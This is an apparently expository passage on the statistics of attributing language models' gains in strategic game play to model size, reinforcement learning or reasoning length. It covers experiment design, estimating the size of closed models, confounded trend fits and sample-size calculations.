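operations ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

An 8-billion-parameter model that writes 16,000 tokens uses nearly as many operations (about 2.6 × 10^14) as a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 2,000 (about 2.8 × 10^14). These estimates leave out the work of relating each token to earlier ones, which grows as the text gets longer.

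The winner can depend on what the researcher holds equal. Suppose the two models have these scores:

| Tokens per move | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| **2,000** | 45 | 52 |
| **16,000** | 56 | 60 |

The larger model leads by 7 points when both models use 2,000 tokens and by 4 when both use 16,000. When compute is roughly equal, with the smaller model using 16,000 tokens and the larger one 2,000, the smaller model leads by 4. Increasing reasoning from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens adds 11 points to the smaller model's score and 8 to the larger one's. Which model leads depends on whether tokens or compute are held equal, so a report has to specify which comparison it made.

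Long prompts can change the result of the calculation, because reading a token takes about as much computation as writing one. The longest rulebook in GENSTRAT's card games has almost 39,000 characters, or around 10,000 tokens. Including the computation for reading it, the small model would use about 4.2 × 10^14 operations for its first move and the large one about 1.7 × 10^15, four times as many. Software can often reuse the computation from reading the rules on later moves.

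Well before current reasoning models existed, researchers used board games to measure the tradeoff between training and computation during play. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, starting from random moves. Jones varied the networks' width and depth, the length of training, and how much they searched possible continuations before each move.

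On a 9 × 9 board, a player trained with ten times as much compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. Training happens once but search happens on every move, so the extra training saves compute overall only if the player is used a lot. Its total search would otherwise have to take more than about ten times the original training compute.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that similar Connect Four and Pentago players made the best use of training compute when their networks were large and training stopped well before the networks finished improving. Smaller networks still had an advantage when time per move was short, because they could search more in that time.

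None of these players was a language model. They were not pretrained on text, so they had nothing to recall from it. They were rewarded only for winning, and the amount of search was a setting that training did not change. In a language model, reinforcement learning changes how long the model reasons and how it uses those tokens, so there may be no fixed rate at which reinforcement learning and longer reasoning can replace each other.

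### A design that varies all three

A complete experiment would use three sizes from one family, three stages of training and three thinking budgets, and would test every combination on both textbook and generated games. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 cells. The stages could be pretraining, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, with the same training at each size. Different comparisons among the cells would then isolate different causes:

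| Cause | Compare | Hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | The three sizes | Training stage, tokens, games |
| Reasoning length | The three budgets | Weights, games |
| Reinforcement learning, apart from length | Models before and after it | Size, tokens, games |
| Recall | Gains on textbook and generated games | The two models, tokens, difficulty |

Holding the number of reasoning tokens fixed leaves out any effect reinforcement learning has by making the model reason for longer. A pretrained model may also fill a large token budget with repetition. To measure the full effect of reinforcement learning, the researcher also has to run every model without fixing its reasoning length, which adds 18 cells to the experiment.

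Even perfect data may not give each cause a single share of the gain. Suppose that models A and B from the original example were the opposite corners of such an experiment, with these scores on generated games:

| | Short reasoning, before RL | Short reasoning, after RL | Long reasoning, before RL | Long reasoning, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 40 | 46 | 41 | 52 |
| **Large model** | 44 | 52 | 46 | 60 |

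Starting from A's score of 40, size alone adds 4 points, reinforcement learning (RL) alone adds 6 and longer reasoning alone adds 1. These add up to only 11 of the 20 points between A and B. When one cause at a time is removed from B, its score of 60 falls by 8 points without the added size, 14 without RL and 8 without the longer reasoning. These drops add up to 30 points. Both sets of figures are right, and they differ because each cause adds more when the others are present.

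A researcher who needs shares that add up to 20 can introduce the three causes in every possible order and average what each one adds. Economists call the result the Shapley value. It gives about 6 points to size, 10 to reinforcement learning and 4 to reasoning length. This is a reasonable way to divide the gain, but the table of scores, not these averages, shows what would happen if a developer changed only one of the causes.

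Measuring an interaction takes far more data than measuring an average effect. With 200 independent games per cell and success rates near 50%, the difference between the largest and smallest models, averaged over all the other settings, has a standard error of about 1.2 points. In the example, reinforcement learning adds 8 points to the large model with short reasoning and 14 with long reasoning. That 6-point difference would have a standard error of about 7 points, and the researcher would need around 2,200 games per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Using the same games in every cell would reduce that number.

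Earlier studies have used parts of this design. Liu and colleagues tested three stages of training in each family, but only one size per family. Jones varied size, training and search together in Hex. For language models, the full experiment requires open weights from every stage, or a developer willing to run it on its own models.

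## Fitting a trend to a handful of closed models

Independent researchers can't run the full experiment on leading commercial models. To explain why those models play better, they can only compare the models' scores with what outsiders know about each one, usually by fitting a line. The line can help predict scores, but it rarely shows what caused a gain.

### What outsiders don't know, and what they use instead

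Developers routinely keep the parameter counts, training compute and data of closed models secret. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that even open-weight releases often omit details such as the mix of pretraining data. The reasoning text can be missing too. Affonso captured internal reasoning for three models that think before answering, but had only the other models' visible replies.

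Researchers therefore use substitutes, and other things can change all of them:

| Substitute | What it stands in for | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Size | Profit margin, hardware, length of answers |
| Speed | Size | Hardware, compression, number of users served at once |
| Release date | Progress in training | Every other difference between old and new models |
| General benchmark scores | Size or capability | Better training methods, practice on similar tests |
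| Recall of facts or famous texts | Size | Length of training, refusals to answer |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that estimates of a model's size from its price and speed are uncertain by a factor of two or more. Affonso paid about $0.153 per trial for Claude Opus 4.6 and about $0.005 for the cheapest models, and found no detectable difference in strategic competence between price tiers. This is weak evidence that size doesn't matter, because the cost of a trial also depends on how much the model writes and on its developer's profit margin.

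Release date varies with almost everything else about a model, so König and colleagues treat it as a prominent confound. Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to size, because training methods keep improving. Li cites an estimate that capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a model could match the scores of one ten times larger released about a year earlier. Larger models also tend to be better at most things. *AI Cartography* (2026), which separates a general factor in benchmark results from more specific skills, found that several of those skills had almost no relationship with size after controlling for how the models were deployed and contributed. A strategy score could therefore rise with size because general ability improves, even if a separate strategic skill does not.

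Recent outside estimates of size rely on what models remember. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, had models predict the next word in passages from widely copied texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. Nikolić combined many accuracy measurements into one index, z, and related it to size by

size = A · e^(Bz)

The fit was close for 19 dense open models (R² = 0.95), and Nikolić then used the method to set lower bounds on the size of 21 closed ones. This assumes that size affects recall much more than other differences between models do. If training length varied widely while size didn't, the index would mostly measure training length.

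Li instead estimated model size by asking 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity, because a model can't work out a fact such as a museum's founding year and has to store it. Li calibrated the test on 93 open models. When Li predicted each model's size using a fit to the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size and 86% were within a factor of three. The 90% prediction interval extends about threefold in either direction, and models that refuse many questions look smaller than they are. For mixture-of-experts models, recall followed total parameters more closely than active ones, so the estimate is a poor guide to computation per token.

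A third method needs only restricted access to a model. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) estimates a model's width, depth and parameter count, partly from response times. Its tests covered 32 open models with at most 30 billion parameters, so they don't show how well the method would work on a frontier model.

A threefold error in estimated size matters more when comparing two models, because the ratio between their sizes is uncertain by a factor of about 4.7 if the errors are independent. Errors in size also flatten a fitted trend. A threefold 90% interval corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.29 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the true sizes have a standard deviation of 0.4 on that scale, random errors this large shrink the slope by about a third, so a real gain of 10 points per tenfold increase in size would appear as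 about 6.6 points.

These methods give a researcher partial data on one suspected cause of better strategic play. None of them estimates reinforcement learning compute, the main rival explanation, so the researcher has almost no data on it.

### When a model changes but its name doesn't

The model behind a product name can change. After correcting rulebooks in their card games, Shadarevian and colleagues reran 542 matches on the same deals. The models' decisions matched the originals 84% to 94% of the time, slightly less often than a model repeats its own answer to an identical prompt (88% to 97%). One of seven pairings, GPT-5.4 against GPT-6 Astra, gave a significantly different result. The researchers suggest that the models may have changed since the tournament, but the corrected rulebooks or chance could also explain the difference. Seven independent tests at the 5% level would produce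 at least one false positive about 30% of the time.

Open models can vary in the same way when researchers use them through an outside service. Li cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 services offering Llama models gave different outputs from Meta's original weights. Shadarevian and colleagues also used an outside service for Llama 3.3 70B, so the model's very low rating may partly reflect the version that service ran.

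A simple precaution is to give every model the same 200 prompts at the beginning and end of a study. If a model repeats 95% of its answers within an hour but only 80% of them a month later, it or its settings have probably changed. Alternating between models also helps, because testing one in April and another in September can make a change in the service look like a difference between the models.

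### Causes that rise together

Suppose that a researcher somehow learns the size N and reinforcement learning compute R of twelve closed models and fits

score = constant + a·log N + c·log R

If developers gave their larger models more reinforcement learning, the logarithms of model size and amount of reinforcement learning will be correlated. The regression can then separate the two effects only by using the few models that break this pattern. A correlation of r multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1/(1 − r²). At r = 0.95, the variance is about 10 times as large, and the standard error about 3.2 times as large.

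Suppose that scores vary around the line with a standard deviation of 5 points, and that each base-10 logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard errors, in points per tenfold increase, would be:

| Effect | Uncorrelated causes | Correlation of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 3.0 | 9.7 |
| Both together | 4.3 | 3.1 |

If the estimated effect of size were 6 points, its 95% interval would run from about −16 to +28. Yet the researcher could estimate the combined effect of a tenfold increase in both size and reasoning compute more precisely than if the two were uncorrelated. The data are good for predicting the next model's performance, provided that its developer keeps raising both together, but not for working out how much of the gain comes from each.

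Leaving one cause out of the regression makes the estimate for the other look more precise, but adds much of the missing cause's effect to it. If a tenfold increase in size adds 2 points and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 8, a regression on size alone would put the effect of size at about 2 + 0.95 × 8 = 9.6 points, with a standard error of only about 3.

Adding more models of the same kind reduces the standard error slowly, since it would take about ten times as many to make up for the correlation. Models that break the pattern help much more. In the example, the researcher could add one model with an unusually large amount of reinforcement learning for its size and one with an unusually small amount. If each were one standard deviation above average on one cause and one below on the other, the standard error for size would fall from 9.7 to less than 4. It would take about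 66 extra models that followed the old pattern to get the same reduction.

Comparing two closed models with the same base but different later training would hold size fixed, as comparing DeepSeek-V3 and R1 does among open models. Outsiders may be able to find such pairs. Li compared the wrong answers that models give about obscure facts, and used the overlap to distinguish models that share weights or a base from independently trained ones.

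### Models from one developer

Ordinary regression treats each model as independent evidence. But models from the same developer share data, training methods and sometimes weights, so one unmeasured improvement can raise all their scores. Of Affonso's 25 models, eight came from OpenAI, six each from Anthropic and Google, two from DeepSeek and one each from three other developers.

The published cooperation rates give a rough estimate of 0.23 for the correlation between two models from the same developer. At that correlation, the 25 models give about as much information on average cooperation as 12 independent models would. The estimate is uncertain because the evidence that developers differ in cooperation is fairly weak.

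A trend across models can rest on less evidence than the number of points suggests. Suppose three developers each release three models, and each developer's models are similar in size and score. The nine points may lie along a rising line, but they provide barely more evidence than three points would. Even if score were unrelated to size, three points would rise steadily by chance one time in six.

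Models from the same developer may seem more or less alike depending on what researchers measure. Shadarevian and colleagues compared choices on 25,489 identical prompts and found that models from the same developer agreed no more often than models from different developers. Models of similar strength did agree more often. This is evidence against each developer's models sharing a strong style of play, but it doesn't show that their ratings are independent, because practice on card games could make all of a developer's models stronger without making them choose alike. In the text that accompanied Affonso's games, Anthropic's models resembled one another closely and OpenAI's did not. One correction for all developers would therefore be too strong for some and too weak for others.

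### A trend in four of six models

Having only a few models to compare is a problem even when their sizes are public. Teo reports that guesses in the beauty contest fell steadily as Qwen 2.5 models got larger, at three of five temperatures, after excluding the 3-billion and 32-billion-parameter models. The reported p-value of 0.042 is 1/24, because four values can be ordered in 24 ways and only one of those is decreasing throughout. This is the lowest p-value that four models can give in this test.

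The calculation would be right if Teo had chosen those four models before seeing any guesses. But there are 15 ways to leave out two models out of six, and leaving out a different pair could also have produced a falling trend. Of the 720 possible orders of six values, 207 contain four values, not necessarily adjacent, that fall from first to last, so the chance of finding such a trend in random data is about 0.29.

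Teo has a reason for excluding the 3-billion-parameter model, whose guess of 0.91 appeared only when its weights were compressed to 4 bits. He has no comparable reason for excluding the 32-billion-parameter model, which guessed 44.44 at every temperature. If only the first exclusion is fair, five values remain, and the chance that a random ordering of them contains four values in descending order is about 0.14 (17 of 120 orders).

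The results at other temperatures don't strengthen the case. At two of them, the rank correlations between size and guess among the four selected models were −0.8 and −0.4, with one-sided p-values of 0.17 and 0.38. The three perfect orderings aren't independent confirmations, because the same models played the same game each time.

When all six sizes are included, the result depends on compression. If 0.91 was the lowest guess, the rank correlation must lie between +0.03 and −0.66, depending on where 44.44 falls among the other guesses. With six models, a correlation has to reach about −0.83 to be significant. Replacing 0.91 with the same model's 8-bit guess of 44.5 would give a correlation between −0.14 and −0.89, which could be significant or far from it. Running all six sizes at 16-bit precision would remove this doubt, but there would still be only six models.

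### Controlling for general capability

To test whether their card-game ratings measured anything beyond general capability, Shadarevian and colleagues compared them with LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which answers people prefer. Ten models also played the six new games of other types, and their results on those games correlated at 0.95 with the card-game ratings but only 0.72 with LMArena.

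A partial correlation removes the part of both game rankings that LMArena predicts and compares what is left. For these ten models, LMArena also has a correlation of about 0.72 with the card-game ratings, so the calculation is

(0.95 − 0.72 × 0.72) / √((1 − 0.72²)(1 − 0.72²)) ≈ 0.90

The 95% interval is wide, from 0.34 to 1.00, because there are only ten models. The researchers had specified an earlier version of the test in advance, using the three games that all ten models had completed by then. That version gave 0.98, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.00.

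This is good evidence that the card-game ratings measure something that LMArena doesn't and that carries over to other games. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4 outperformed their LMArena ranks in both the card games and the new games, while Claude Fable 5.1 and Qwen 3.5 underperformed theirs in both. Someone choosing a model for negotiation would learn more from these ratings than from LMArena.

The result doesn't prove that strategic skill is separate from general capability, because controlling for an imperfect measure of general capability removes only part of its effect. Suppose both sets of games measured general capability perfectly, and LMArena measured it with enough error to have a correlation of 0.72 with each. The partial correlation between the two sets, controlling for LMArena, would then be 1, even though both measured only general capability.

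The cause is also unclear. Greater size, more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning could each improve a model's results on both sets of games and produce the same correlation. The researchers used LMArena to control for one rival explanation but had no comparable measures for the others.

### Predicting scores without knowing compute

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, developed a way to study trends across models that other people had trained. An ordinary scaling law relates compute to performance in models trained for the purpose. They used 77 existing open models from 21 families and related two things in turn:

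ability = θ · log C + ν

log-odds of success on a harder task = β · ability + α

Here C is training compute, and "ability" stands for a few numbers that summarise a model's scores on standard benchmarks. Three such numbers captured about 97% of the variation between models, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. β and α are the same for all model families, but θ and ν differ because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others.

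The second equation needs no compute figures, so it also works for closed models. Ruan and colleagues used it to predict GPT-4's score on tests of multi-step tasks from the results of weaker models. They also fitted curves to 47 open models that had used no more compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the results of 30 larger ones. Benchmark scores gave much more accurate predictions than compute did. The researchers published their curves before newer models came out, and four months later found that the curves predicted the results of 20 new models well, including Llama 3.1 405B.

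Researchers have sometimes expressed a model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. This unit is convenient, but it doesn't measure the compute that the developer actually used, so a small model with excellent training could have a high figure.

Later tests support the method for prediction but also show why families matter. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) predicted results on 19 held-out subtasks, and a model based only on parameter count did worst. The paper's own method had a lower error than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the paper's method would happen 18% of the time. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025), a simple baseline that used compute and model family did slightly better than a more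 complex model of underlying skills, but the compute figure is missing for closed models.

Trends can also change over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used about 7,000 saved models to estimate the score that only the best 2% exceed at each level of pretraining compute. They fitted curves to earlier models and checked them on later ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models above the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected share. In mathematics, the curve kept rising over time, so newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute. Strategic play could follow either pattern, and a researcher would have to test a fitted trend on later models to find out which.

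Observational studies are still worth doing. As König and colleagues explain, controlled experiments at frontier scale cost too much for almost everyone. Experiments on small models can separate causes, but they may not generalise to large models, and they can't reveal an ability that appears only above a certain size. Observational studies cover the large models themselves and many training methods. They can also refute strong claims, as Gemma 4 31B's wins over Llama 3.3 70B refute the idea that size alone determines strategic play.

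To make a causal claim, a researcher has to assume that models with different amounts of the suspected cause are otherwise comparable, or that the analysis has adjusted for every relevant difference. König and colleagues note that observational data alone can't test this assumption. Pooling model families can also hide differences between them. If a tenfold increase in size adds 8 points in one family and 2 in another, a pooled estimate of 5 is wrong for both. The most defensible uses of an observational trend are to forecast scores and to decide which cause to test in an experiment.

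### How many games and how many models

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a newer model's gain is 10 points larger on textbook games than on generated ones. That requires four scores, for two models on two kinds of game. If all four are near 50% and the plays are independent, the number of plays needed for each score, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² = 784

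Repeated plays of one game aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands the rules will probably lose again. If each game has m plays and results within a game have a correlation of ρ, the researcher needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many plays. With ρ = 0.05, the requirements for each score are:

| Plays per game | Games needed | Total plays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 784 | 784 |
| 10 | 114 | about 1,140 |
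| 100 | 47 | about 4,700 |
| 1,000 | 40 | about 40,000 |

Adding games helps much more than repeating the same ones. Increasing the plays per game from 100 to 1,000 reduces the number of games needed by only seven and requires about 35,000 more plays. With fewer than 40 games, no number of repeats would be enough.

These figures assume that each score comes from a different set of games. When both models play the same games, differences in difficulty that affect them equally cancel out, and the study can be smaller. Its required size then depends on the correlation between gains on the same game, which a pilot study can estimate.

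Playing more games doesn't increase the number of models in the sample. If the true correlation between log size and score were 0.7, a study would need 14 independent models for an 80% chance of a significant result. At 0.5, it would need 29. With twelve models, a study would detect a correlation of 0.5 only about 38% of the time, even before allowing for correlated causes, errors in the size estimates or shared developers.

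### Leaving models out and predicting new ones

A researcher who has fitted a trend can first check how much it depends on any one model or developer. The 11 models for which Shadarevian and colleagues list both a card-game rating and an LMArena score provide an example. The table shows how the relationship changes when each developer's models are absent:

| Developer left out | Models left out | Rank correlation | Chips per 100 LMArena points |
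|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.75 | 1.77 |
| Meta | 1 | 0.66 | 1.41 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.70 | 1.84 |
| Alibaba | 1 | 0.70 | 1.76 |
| Google | 4 | 0.71 | 1.80 |
| Anthropic | 2 | 0.78 | 1.87 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0.83 | 1.71 |

The relationship is positive in every row, so no single developer's models produce it. Its strength depends heavily on Meta's one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is far below the rest on both measures. Without Llama, the line accounts for 68% of the variation in ratings, down from 91%. The 91% figure alone would make the line look more reliable among the top models than it is.

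Predicting models that played no part in the fit is a harder test. It is best to hold out the newest ones, since those are the models a trend is supposed to predict. Eight of the 11 models played in the spring tournament, and a line fitted to them gives these predictions for the three that joined in September:

| Model | Predicted from LMArena | Developer's best spring model | Actual rating |
|---|---|---|---|
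| GPT-6 Astra | +0.46 | +0.64 | +0.72 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.90 | +0.63 | +0.63 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.99 | +0.45 | +0.45 |

The line ranks the three models in reverse order and misses by 0.36 chips on average. Assuming that each new model would equal its developer's best earlier one gives an average error of 0.03 chips. With only three models and ratings uncertain by about 0.2 chips, that close agreement is partly luck, but the comparison shows why a trend in size or compute should have to beat a simple guess based on the developer. Publishing predictions before the next models are released, as Ruan and colleagues did, prevents anyone from adjusting the trend afterwards to fit the results.
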